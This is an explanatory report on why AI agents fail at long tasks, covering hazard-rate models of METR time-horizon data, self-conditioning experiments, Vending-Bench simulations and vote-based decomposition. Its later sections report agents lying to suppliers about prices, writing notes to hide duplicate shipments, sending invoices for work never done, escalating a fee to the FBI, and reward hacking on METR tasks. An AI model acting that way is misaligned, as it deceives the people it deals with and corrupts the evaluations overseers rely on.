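These formulas are hard to test directly because nobody knows how many steps a real task has. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used human working time instead. METR had tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and estimated how long each would take a skilled person. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of a fatal error in the next minute of work, given none so far, is always the same. Minutes are measured in the person's working time, however fast the agent runs.

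If the hazard rate is *h*, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

S(*t*) = exp(−*ht*).

This is *p*ⁿ with very small steps. It is also the formula for radioactive decay, so each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, equal to ln 2/*h*. In METR's terms, this is the 50% time horizon, *T*₅₀. Setting S(*t*) equal to a required success rate *q* and solving for *t* gives the horizon at that rate:

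*T*(*q*) = *T*₅₀ × ln *q* / ln 0.5.

The 80% horizon is therefore about a third of the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of it, the 99% horizon 1/69 and the 99.9% horizon about 1/700. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. It would finish a five-day migration about 3% of the time. To finish one 99% of the time, it would need a 50% horizon of 345 working days.

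Ord fitted exponential curves to METR's results for six agents and found that they matched about as well overall as METR's curves, better for some agents and worse for others. He considered the exponential the better starting assumption because it has one adjustable number and METR's curve has two. But he judged the match from plots and called for a formal statistical comparison. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. If the hazard were constant, a 50% horizon of 59 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and the difference from METR's estimate is well within the uncertainty.

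The 50% and 80% horizons had also been doubling at almost the same rate, every 212 and 213 days respectively. Ord points out that, whether or not the hazard is constant, the horizon doubles at every success rate if and only if the hazard halves at every point in a task. Newer models therefore seemed to be making proportionally fewer errors throughout a task. If the doubling time stayed at seven months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did.

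People, by contrast, did better on long tasks than a constant hazard predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Perhaps people are better at noticing and fixing their earlier mistakes. But METR's human results combine people of different abilities, and Ord warned that such a mixture would look better than exponential on long tasks even if each person had a constant hazard.

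### A hazard that falls

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, which engineers use to describe how machine parts fail:

S(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/λ)^κ).

The scale λ stretches or shrinks the whole curve. The shape κ determines how the hazard changes during a task. If κ is 1, the hazard is constant and this is Ord's model. If κ is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for a part that wears out. If κ is below 1, the hazard falls, so the longer an agent has gone without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute. At κ = 0.6, the hazard drops by about a quarter each time the elapsed time doubles.

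Zhao gives Hamilton's estimates of κ as between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. In early February, less than two weeks after Hamilton's analysis appeared, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that AI agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". He was persuaded because κ was below 1, by a statistically significant margin, for every model. The better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well. Ord put the typical value of κ at about 0.6 and saw little change in it as models improved, with progress coming from λ instead.

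The lower κ makes high reliability much harder to reach. Solving the Weibull formula for the horizon at success rate *q* gives

*T*(*q*) = *T*₅₀ × (ln *q* / ln 0.5)^(1/κ).

For 99% success, the part in brackets is 1/69. With κ at 0.6, raising this to the power 1/κ makes the 99% horizon roughly 1/1,200 of the 50% horizon. With κ at 0.9, the ratio would be about 1/110. For the same 50% horizon, a small uncertainty about κ therefore changes the estimated 99% horizon by a factor of ten.

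Beyond the 50% horizon, the effect reverses. On a task eight times as long as its 50% horizon, an agent with a constant hazard succeeds 0.4% of the time, and one with κ = 0.6 succeeds 9% of the time. The human κ of 0.37 gives 22%, which agrees with the result above 20% that had puzzled Ord. A person with the same 50% horizon as an agent would therefore do better than the agent on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

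Claude Opus 4.5 didn't fit the pattern as Ord expected. It had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon, which a human-like κ would explain perfectly. Hamilton instead estimated that its κ was like other models' and its λ was like people's. Ord suspected that the data for any single model were too noisy to settle the question.

### Easy tasks and hard tasks

The choice of tasks alone could produce a falling hazard, even though such a hazard suggests that agents get better at a task as they work on it. Suppose that half the tasks of every length are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. Each kind has a constant hazard. At one hour, the agent succeeds at 96% of the easy tasks and 50% of the hard ones, or 73% overall. At eight hours, it succeeds at 71% of the easy tasks and almost none of the hard ones, or 36% overall. At 16 hours,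 it succeeds at 25% overall. The overall rates alone would imply a hazard of about 32% per hour over the first hour and 4% per hour between eight and 16. This hazard falls, even though the agent never gets better at a task, because nearly all the long tasks that it completes are easy ones.

Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first essay. Zhao proved that any Weibull curve with κ of 1 or less could come from a mixture of tasks that all have constant hazards, and that a rising hazard within each task could produce the same curve. When Zhao simulated tasks of varying difficulty with constant hazards, the fitted κ was 0.53, lower than the value that changed Ord's mind. The same doubt applies to the difference between people and models, because pooling people of different abilities lowers their κ.

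These explanations call for different precautions. If the chance of failing at the next step really falls as an agent works through a task, a company should concentrate its checks near the beginning and avoid replacing an agent that is far along. If the chance only appears to fall because some tasks are easier than others, a long run without failure is mainly evidence that the task was easy, and the company would do better to find out which tasks are hard before assigning them.

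Running the same task several times can help distinguish these explanations. If an agent's chance of success depended only on a task's length, repeated runs would often have different outcomes. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that in METR's data on 228 tasks, 83% of the sets of runs either all succeeded or all failed. The expected figure would be about 60% if the runs were independent and METR's type of curve gave the right success rates. So tasks of similar length differ a good deal in how hard they are for a particular agent.

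Zhao used the repeated runs to remove the effect of this variety. None of the main analyses showed a falling hazard within tasks. The hazard appeared to rise for all five leading models in METR's older data, and for three of the five that Zhao could analyse in the same way in the newer data. The newer result is fragile because it disappears for all ten leading models when the analysis includes only tasks that METR timed with real people.

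Even the rising hazard depends on the assumption that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this with the chains of sums. Qwen3-8B got the same first 24 steps right in 87% of runs when the chain ended there, but in only 72% when the chain continued to step 48. The effect was larger for gpt-oss-20b, a model from a different family, with chains of 48 and 96 steps. Much of the drop in accuracy came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. These were small models doing arithmetic, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents. But if long tasks are harder from their first step, a success rate that falls with length partly reflects difficulty, and dividing that rate by the number of minutes doesn't give the agent's chance of failing in each minute.

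### Telling the curves apart

METR itself uses neither an exponential nor a Weibull curve. It fits a logistic curve to success against the logarithm of task length, which amounts to

S(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*T*₅₀)^*b*),

where *b* controls how steeply success falls. With *b* = 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Suppose three agents each have a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the length of the billing migration, but follow different curves.

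| | Constant hazard | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | Logistic, *b* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 13 hours | 6 hours | 10 hours |
| 90% horizon | 6 hours | 1.7 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 97.8% horizon | 76 minutes | 8 minutes | 53 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 35 minutes | 2 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Success on an 80-hour task | 25% | 35% | 33% |
| Success on a 400-hour task | 0.1% | 6% | 9% |

If its costs stayed the same, the company in the earlier example could stop checking at the 97.8% row. At that level, an agent with an even chance of completing a week's work could be left alone for more than an hour or for less than ten minutes, depending on the curve.

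The existing data aren't enough to tell whether the logistic or the Weibull curve is right. The logistic fitted slightly better in Hamilton's analysis, but Ord slightly preferred the Weibull because it seemed more plausible in advance. The two curves' estimates of the 99% horizon differed by a factor of 20. For other purposes, the choice of curve hardly matters. On puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming problems, *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found that exponential and logistic curves gave much the same ranking of models and horizons of similar size.

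A logistic curve with two adjustable numbers also has trouble fitting both high and low success rates. METR (2026) explains in a note on the limitations of time horizons that improving on tasks a model rarely completes can lower its 80% horizon, because the whole curve becomes less steep. METR (2026) reports in a later note on modelling assumptions that most reasonable alternatives reduce the recent 50% horizons and often increase the 80% ones, generally within the already wide margins of error.

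Nguyen and Fithian estimated the shape of the curve from the data and predicted held-out results better than a logistic did. They found that difficulty barely rises between two minutes and 30 minutes of human time, then climbs steadily. A constant hazard can't produce this pattern, because it implies that an agent with a half-life of ten minutes should succeed on 87% of two-minute tasks but only 13% of 30-minute ones. At least in that range, human time is a poor measure of how many chances an agent has to fail.

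Very short tasks would best distinguish the Weibull from the other two curves. On 1,000 different two-minute tasks, the Weibull agent in the table would fail about ten times and each of the others about once. The tasks would need unusually clear instructions and accurate scoring, because if 1% of them were faulty, that alone would produce ten failures. Very long tasks would distinguish a constant hazard from the other two. On 100 tasks of 400 hours each, the agent with a constant hazard would probably never succeed, while the others would succeed six and nine times. But one person would need about 20 years to do those tasks for comparison.

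Neither test would show whether the hazard changes within a task. Zhao recommends measuring this by recording whether each run is still correct at fixed checkpoints, and by giving agents the same task at two lengths. In the billing migration, testers could check the converted records at the end of each day, then compare Monday's results with those of an agent assigned only Monday's work.

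## Why do AI agents lose track of long tasks, and what keeps them going?

An agent that can do every step of a job may still fail at the whole job. Some of these failures are due to chance, because a small risk of error at each step adds up over a hundred steps. But agents also get worse at steps they did perfectly at the start, and they sometimes ignore instructions that are still in the prompt. Developers can look for the causes of those other failures and, in some cases, remove them.

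### Following somebody else's plan

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) presents a task that requires almost no planning or knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that pairs five-letter English words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. Because the model is given both the plan (which words to look up) and the knowledge (their values), it only has to carry out the steps.

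The researchers tested seven open models with between 4 billion and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right every time. By turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made a mistake. A constant accuracy of 95.5% per turn would produce the same result, but these models started at 100% and got steadily worse. Larger models lasted for more turns, even though most of the smaller ones could do a single step perfectly.

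Two possible reasons for the decline are that the prompt gets longer and that it fills up with the model's own mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors. They then checked whether the model updated the latest total correctly, even if that total was wrong, so that an early mistake did not automatically make later answers count as wrong.

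Both explanations were partly right. Even with a flawless history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, and it fell further as the history contained more errors. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it arises because much of a model's training consists of predicting how a text continues, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another one. Greater size helped only with the drop in accuracy caused by longer prompts. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, but they too got worse as the errors in it increased.

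Thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did not have this problem. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. Thinking also let models do more in a single turn. One test measured the largest number of words that a model could add up at once at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 without written reasoning failed at two. R1, its thinking counterpart, managed about 200, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 more than 1,000. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

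Self-conditioning would make an agent's hazard rise during a task, the pattern Zhao found for some models in METR's data. It probably matters less for agents built on thinking models. But the experiment repeats a single action, and its main score gives no credit for correcting a mistake. The billing migration requires hundreds of different actions, and the agent isn't given a plan.

### Where longer tasks break

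*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studied failures in more realistic work. The researchers lengthened short tasks in four domains (websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms) by inserting extra steps or joining several tasks together. They tested GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, and 36% of the 3,132 runs succeeded.

In every domain, success held steady or declined slowly, then dropped sharply. With the robot arms, GPT-5 models succeeded 93% of the time on the shortest tasks, then 41%, 26% and 7% as the tasks got longer. Errors at the original rate can't explain such a steep fall, because even ten independent tasks with a 93% chance each would all succeed nearly half the time.

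Wang and colleagues sorted the failures into seven types:

- *Environment*: the agent does not register that something has changed or that a command has failed.
- *Instruction*: the request is unclear, or the agent misses part of it.
- *False assumption*: the agent treats a guess as a fact.
- *Planning error*: the agent chooses the wrong steps or the wrong order.
- *Catastrophic forgetting*: an earlier instruction is still in the prompt, but the agent stops following it.
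- *Memory limitation*: the information has dropped out of the prompt, or a summary has left it out.
- *History error accumulation*: the agent builds on an early mistake as if it were correct.

A language model sorted the failures into categories. On 40 failed runs, its labels matched a human expert's with an agreement score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Two human experts scored only 0.61 against each other, so the categories leave much room for judgement.

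| | Websites | Operating systems | Databases | Robot arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 767 | 2,146 | 84 | 135 |
| Success rate | 24% | 40% | 37% | 42% |
| Planning errors, as a share of failures | 75% | 37% | 79% | 95% |
| Next most common failure | Environment, 11% | Instruction, 26% | False assumption, 7.5% | Very few others |

Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures come to dominate as tasks get longer, but their published shares don't establish this, because they compare domains and models, not short tasks and long ones. In the robot domain, the model wrote out all the movements in advance and a simulator carried them out, so the design left little opportunity for any failure except a bad plan. Many of the longer web tasks bundle unrelated errands, such as summarising the reviews of a brush and finding the cost of a cancelled order. A company could give those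 errands to different people, which it could not do with the steps of the billing migration.

Memory limitations accounted for 18% of GPT-5-mini's failures but only 2% of Claude Sonnet 4's. Claude's failures more often came from missing a change in the environment (33%) or part of the instructions (17%). A larger memory would therefore have helped GPT-5-mini much more than Claude.

Some runs are stranger than the categories suggest. One agent had to report the total of a cancelled order. It found the figure, $365.42, but kept leaving the page to browse video games until it reached the 60-step limit. Another had to count the errors in a set of log files. It noticed that its results had eight lines instead of seven and opened the file to find out why, but then it counted the files in an unrelated folder.

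### The shop that called the FBI

The best-known failures of this kind come from a simulated vending machine. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave agents $500 and a machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The agent had to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and collect the cash. Each day's work is simple, but a run could last 2,000 messages and more than 20 million tokens.

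Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model tested, finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and unsold stock over five runs. One person, who played for five hours, finished with $844. But Claude's worst run ended with $476 and no sales, and every model had runs that went wrong.

The trouble usually began after a supplier confirmed an order and gave an expected arrival date. The agent would try to stock the machine on the morning of that date, although the goods might not arrive until later in the day. When this failed, the agent treated it as a crisis. A person would probably have waited a few hours and tried again.

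In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, found that the $2 fee was still leaving the account, and reported this to the FBI as a cybercrime. The business still had $476 of its original $500. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and eventually gave the supplier one second to pay $30,926.50. An agent using o3-mini began typing the names of its tools instead of calling them, and did nothing useful for about 1,300 messages. Agents rarely recovered, but one using Gemini 2.0 Flash reread an old delivery email after hundreds of idle messages and started selling again.

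These runs look like self-conditioning on a larger scale, with each alarmed message making another more likely, but that is a guess because nobody edited the histories as Sinha and colleagues did. Backlund and Petersson tested whether a full memory caused the failures. The agents could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of their history, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after reaching that limit. Across nine models, the day memory filled up was barely correlated (0.17) with the day sales stopped.

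Recent models no longer collapse like this in the successor test. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* runs for a simulated year, or 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. According to the company, the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year and show no sign of deteriorating. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), from September, gives these average final balances over six runs:

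| Developer | Model | Final balance |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |

These agents keep their businesses going but don't run them very well. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, roughly four times as much as the best model, according to Epoch AI's summary of the test, *Vending-Bench 2*. That estimate doesn't come from a person playing for a year. Newer models don't always do better. For example, Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5.

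### Training on longer tasks

Reinforcement learning lets a model attempt a task many times, scores the results, and adjusts the model so that the actions in successful attempts become more likely. In principle this addresses self-conditioning, because ordinary training rewards a plausible continuation even if the text so far is full of mistakes, whereas reinforcement learning rewards recovering from them. It also removes the need for people to demonstrate the whole task, which would be very expensive for work that lasts a week.

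The results for thinking models are the best evidence that reinforcement learning works. R1 had much more of it than DeepSeek-V3 and could add far more numbers in one turn, even when V3 also wrote out its reasoning. The Qwen3 models that resisted self-conditioning had also gone through reinforcement learning. But Sinha and colleagues point out that these models may also have resisted it because the software removes their earlier reasoning from the prompt, so they approach each turn more independently. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of training from the effect of the shorter history.

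R1's training didn't consist of week-long projects either. Long training tasks are expensive, as Ngo pointed out, and the model learns less from each attempt. If an agent completes a 100-step task 1% of the time, developers need about 100 attempts to get one success, and the success alone doesn't show which steps mattered. Giving partial credit for intermediate results gives the model more to learn from. In the billing migration, for example, a trainer could score the converted records before scoring the final invoices. But the model may then learn to raise its intermediate scores in ways that make the finished job worse.

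### Notes and external memory

A scaffold can store information outside the prompt and let the agent retrieve it later. This should keep the agent from losing details from days earlier, provided that it writes down the right things and looks them up at the right time.

The agents in the original Vending-Bench often wrote notes without reading them back. They had a notepad, a table for storing named facts and a searchable database. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary every day, including whether the day had been good or bad, but never read them again. The human player used the notepad mainly for suppliers' addresses and account numbers, which somebody running a shop will need later.

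Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini the latest 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens of its history, and it did worse with more memory. This is weak evidence against long memories in general, because they ran each setting only five times and the results varied widely. But it fits the finding that a longer prompt lowers accuracy even when everything in it is correct.

Sinha and colleagues tried the opposite, deleting old turns from the prompt. Accuracy improved significantly because the model had fewer mistakes to imitate. This works on their task because the running total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. In the billing migration, the database does not record why 600 customers get a discount. If the scaffold deletes the conversation that explains it, the agent may mistake the discounts for errors and change them on Thursday.

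Better notes can't fix every kind of forgetting. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that set a shop's filter to new goods only and, after a long search, added a renewed item to the cart. The instruction was still in its prompt, but the agent needed a reminder at the moment of purchase. Vending-Bench 2 has a reminder system and better tools for taking notes, and its top models stay coherent for a year. But the models improved at the same time, so the scores don't show how much the tools contributed.

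Notes can also preserve mistakes and misconduct. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy in its notes to hide duplicate shipments from suppliers. An agent that reads such a note 100 days later will treat it as an instruction, as will any agent that takes over the work.

Researchers are starting to study handovers like that directly. *The Agent Board* (November 2026), a paper on coordinating agents whose work outlasts a single conversation, lists a benchmark called Handoff Debt, which measures how much a coding agent has to rediscover when it takes over an interrupted task. The paper also proposes a benchmark for long-running coordination. It acknowledges that nobody has yet measured whether its own system keeps the guarantees it offers.

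Continual learning would go further than notes by changing the model itself as it works. People usually get better at a task with practice, as an engineer might after moving ten billing systems. The agents in these tests did not learn this way. On day 365, a vending agent was using the same model as on day one, plus any notes it had written.

### Checking against tests

Notes help an agent remember what it has done, and tests help it check whether its work is correct. An agent that compares trial invoices with real ones can fix the conversion code before anybody receives a bill. If it catches and fixes most of its errors this way, it can complete a much longer plan.

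That benefit depends on what the test can detect. The database agent that Wang and colleagues used had a component called the Refiner, which ran each query and revised any in which it found errors. The agent still succeeded in only 31 of 84 runs. In one failure, a user asked for several statistics about the high schools in a Californian county, including enrolment and test scores. The agent wrote a query that only counted the schools with many poor pupils. The query ran without an error, so the Refiner did not revise it. The Refiner may have prevented many other failures, but Wang and colleagues did not run the agent without it to check.

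An agent may fail to fix a mistake even after a test catches it, as happened with the agent that had eight lines instead of seven. An agent can also misread the result of a check and overreact. The vending agents found out quickly enough that they couldn't stock the machine, but they took this as proof that the goods were missing when the goods just hadn't arrived yet.

For these reasons, self-checking works best where a test covers nearly everything the user cares about and a failed test makes the cause fairly clear. Programming often meets both conditions. In the billing migration, a test that compares the old and new totals would catch a sales tax rounding error, but not a discount missing from both databases.

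### A million moves by vote

Another way to handle long tasks is to give each model call very little to do. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tried this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks, the shortest solution takes 2^*D* − 1 moves, so 20 disks require 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading models usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks but failed almost completely as the number grew.

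MAKER prompts the model separately for each move. The prompt contains the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model replies with the next move and the resulting position. MAKER sends the same prompt several times and counts each reply as a vote. It accepts the first answer to lead every other answer by *k* votes, then starts the next move with a fresh prompt.

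Suppose each vote is right with probability *p*, and that all the wrong votes agree with each other, which is the worst case. The chance that the right answer wins is

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

If each vote is right 99% of the time, the chance of accepting a wrong move is about (0.01/0.99)^*k*. The chance of a perfect run is the chance of accepting the right move, raised to the power of 1,048,575.

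| Lead required (*k*) | Chance of a wrong move | Expected wrong moves in the run | Chance of a perfect run | Average votes per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | practically 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | 107 | practically 0 | 2.04 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 1.1 | 34% | 3.06 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% | 4.08 |

Raising the required lead *k* from 3 to 4 takes a third more computation and turns a probable failure into a near-certain success. The required lead grows very slowly with the length of the plan. For a plan a thousand times as long, *k* = 5 would give about a 90% chance of a perfect run, and *k* = 6 would give 99.9%.

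Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a small non-reasoning model, with *k* = 3. Its error rate on this task was about one in 1,000, not one in 100, so the formula predicts a perfect run 99.9% of the time, and the system did get every move right.

The calculation assumes that votes are independent. If a particular move confuses the model so that 60% of its votes go to the same wrong answer, voting makes things worse. That answer wins 77% of the time when the required lead is three votes, and 98% when it is ten. Meyerson and colleagues found some moves that were unusually difficult for no apparent reason, including one that took 18 rounds of voting. To reduce these shared errors, MAKER threw away any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Long replies were a sign of confusion, with an error rate of around 10%. Before this filtering, the first two votes were both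 wrong on many more moves than would be expected if errors were independent.

Errors are harder to keep independent in ordinary work. If every copy of a model lacked the spreadsheet of discounts, they would all vote for the same wrong invoice. Using different models or rewording the prompt might make some errors more independent, but it wouldn't supply the missing spreadsheet.

MAKER also relied on people to divide up the task and supply the strategy. Voting works reliably for each move because a move is small and has one right answer. At *k* = 4 and 99% accuracy per move, the same reliability would cost about 2.7 times as much if each reply had to contain 100 moves, and about 23,000 times as much if it had to contain 1,000, because almost no reply of that length would be entirely correct. Real projects rarely come divided into pieces with one right answer each. For example, two good engineers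 might write different conversion code that works equally well. Meyerson and colleagues have begun to let agents propose and vote on ways to divide a task, with promising early results in multiplying large numbers.

The researchers acknowledge that a short computer program could solve the puzzle perfectly. They chose it to test whether language models could carry out a very long sequence without error. But this version of the puzzle is not a long-horizon task in the sense that matters for the threshold. The position of the disks is all the next worker needs to know, so a company could give each move to a different stranger with a one-page brief. The result is strong evidence that errors need not accumulate in work already broken up this way, but it provides little evidence about how much work people can break up.

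Sinha and colleagues also found that majority voting improved results only marginally on their adding task. One likely reason voting helped more in MAKER is that each voter there gets a fresh prompt with no history of mistakes.

### Which failures remain

By late 2026, agents work for long periods without losing track of the task. *The Agent Board* describes 46 tasks on computer terminals in which the average run takes 239 rounds, 9.8 million tokens and 89 minutes. The best agents in the vending simulation complete a simulated year. The emails to the FBI came mostly from older models, and Sinha and colleagues' results suggest that thinking before acting removed at least one cause of such failures.

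Current models still have smaller lapses, and Andon Labs says they "misremember prices all the time". The company therefore counts a false price as a lie only if the right figure was in the prompt or the model's reasoning shows that it invented the number. By this standard, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all lied to suppliers. Opus once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts. An agent that does this hasn't lost track of its goal, so better memory would not help and might make its lies more consistent.

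Agents also still go inactive for long periods. The original vending agents sometimes went days without ordering stock. *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes how the startup Bottleneck Labs gave seven agents $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. Almost all of them chose to sleep for most of that time, and one slept for more than 40 hours straight. None earned anything. An agent using Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it, and then it sent strangers invoices for $12,431 for work it had not done. The startup cancelled the invoices.

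Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports that agents running real shops handled small tasks well but struggled with long-term planning and made no meaningful profit, even with regular human help. Andon Labs' newest test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, lets agents start their own online businesses. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five businesses from November 30, with $1,000 for each business and no human help. All 15 businesses lost money, and together they made 12 sales. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but came first because it lost the least, an average of $89 per business.

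Few human founders would make a profit in 77 hours either, so these losses are poor evidence that the agents lost track of what they were doing. A fairer test would run for months and include people working with the same money and rules. It would also need different scoring, because this test gave first place to an agent that sold nothing.

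## How long a task can AI agents complete?

METR measures tasks by how long they take a person, which makes it easier to compare agents across different kinds of work and over several years than profits and losses do. A balance of $15,515 from a simulated vending machine can't usefully be compared with a score on a programming test, and the models of 2023 weren't tested on the same simulation. In 2019, the best models could complete tasks that take a person two seconds, and in late 2026 they could complete tasks that take about a working week. The recent figures are the least certain, because METR has struggled to find tasks long enough to test the newest models.

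### From tasks to a time horizon

The method comes from Kwa, West and colleagues' *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which METR published in March 2025 and later revised as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

METR starts by choosing tasks that people can't easily split up. Its guide to the measure, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that 1,000 one-hour maths problems are not a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could do one each. Searching ten million words of text for a single fact doesn't count as a long task either. The typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Tasks also have to be self-contained and clearly specified, and a program has to be able to score them.

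The original suite had 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours. In one nine-minute task, the agent has to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. In a 56-minute task, it has to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. The last seven were machine learning research problems, which METR rated at eight hours each. The billing migration, at about 40 hours, would have been longer than any task in the suite.

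METR then hires skilled people to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. They have about five years of relevant experience on average. For the original suite, they made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, METR calls it a four-hour task. METR estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which it had no human timings.

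METR first tries a new model on a small, separate set of tasks to find a scaffold that suits it. It then runs the agent six times on every task in the main suite, up to a limit on time and tokens. Each run counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, a run succeeds when the agent reaches a level that METR sets from human performance.

Some runs succeed only because the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work, a behavior researchers call reward hacking. METR looks for suspicious runs using language models, keyword searches and checks by its staff, and several reviewers decide whether to rescore them. The process usually takes at least a week or two.

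Finally, METR fits the logistic curve described earlier to the results. If *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, the odds of success are

*p* / (1 − *p*) = (*T*₅₀/*t*)^*b*.

Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate *q*:

*T*(*q*) = *T*₅₀ × ((1 − *q*)/*q*)^(1/*b*).

Suppose an agent attempts 20 tasks at each of four lengths, once each.

| Task length | Successes out of 20 | Success rate | Odds of success |
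|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 18 | 90% | 9 to 1 |
| 1 hour | 15 | 75% | 3 to 1 |
| 4 hours | 10 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 16 hours | 5 | 25% | 1 to 3 |

Each time the tasks get four times as long, the odds of success fall to a third of what they were, so *b* is ln 3/ln 4, or about 0.79. The horizon is four hours at 50% success and about 42 minutes at 80% success, where (1 − *q*)/*q* is a quarter. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

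Real results never fit a curve this closely, so METR uses the values of *b* and *T*₅₀ that make the observed successes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. To get a confidence interval, it draws families, tasks and runs at random from its data, refits the curve, and repeats this thousands of times.

The long tasks strongly influence the fit. Suppose the agent in the table appeared to pass ten of the 16-hour tasks, but reviewers found that it had cheated on five of them. Counting those five as passes would raise the fitted 50% horizon from four hours to about nine, but lower the 80% horizon from 42 minutes to 36, because the curve would be less steep.

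### What a horizon does not mean

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 12 hours, though many people think it means an agent can work for 12 hours without stopping. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions and often write code in one go. An agent can also run for a very long time while doing only things that would each take a person little time, as the vending agents did.

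METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. It then put the model's horizon at two hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent has a 50% chance on each two-hour task, or that it can do exactly half of them every time. If a company's task is one that the agent always completes, the company would learn much more from trying the agent on it a few times than from the published horizon.

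### From two seconds to 16 hours

The March 2025 paper estimated the time horizon of the best model of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at about 50 minutes, and later analyses put it at up to an hour. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. From GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon doubled roughly every seven months. The revised paper added OpenAI's o3, at 110 minutes, and estimated the doubling time at 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. O3 was well above the trend, an early hint that progress had sped up.

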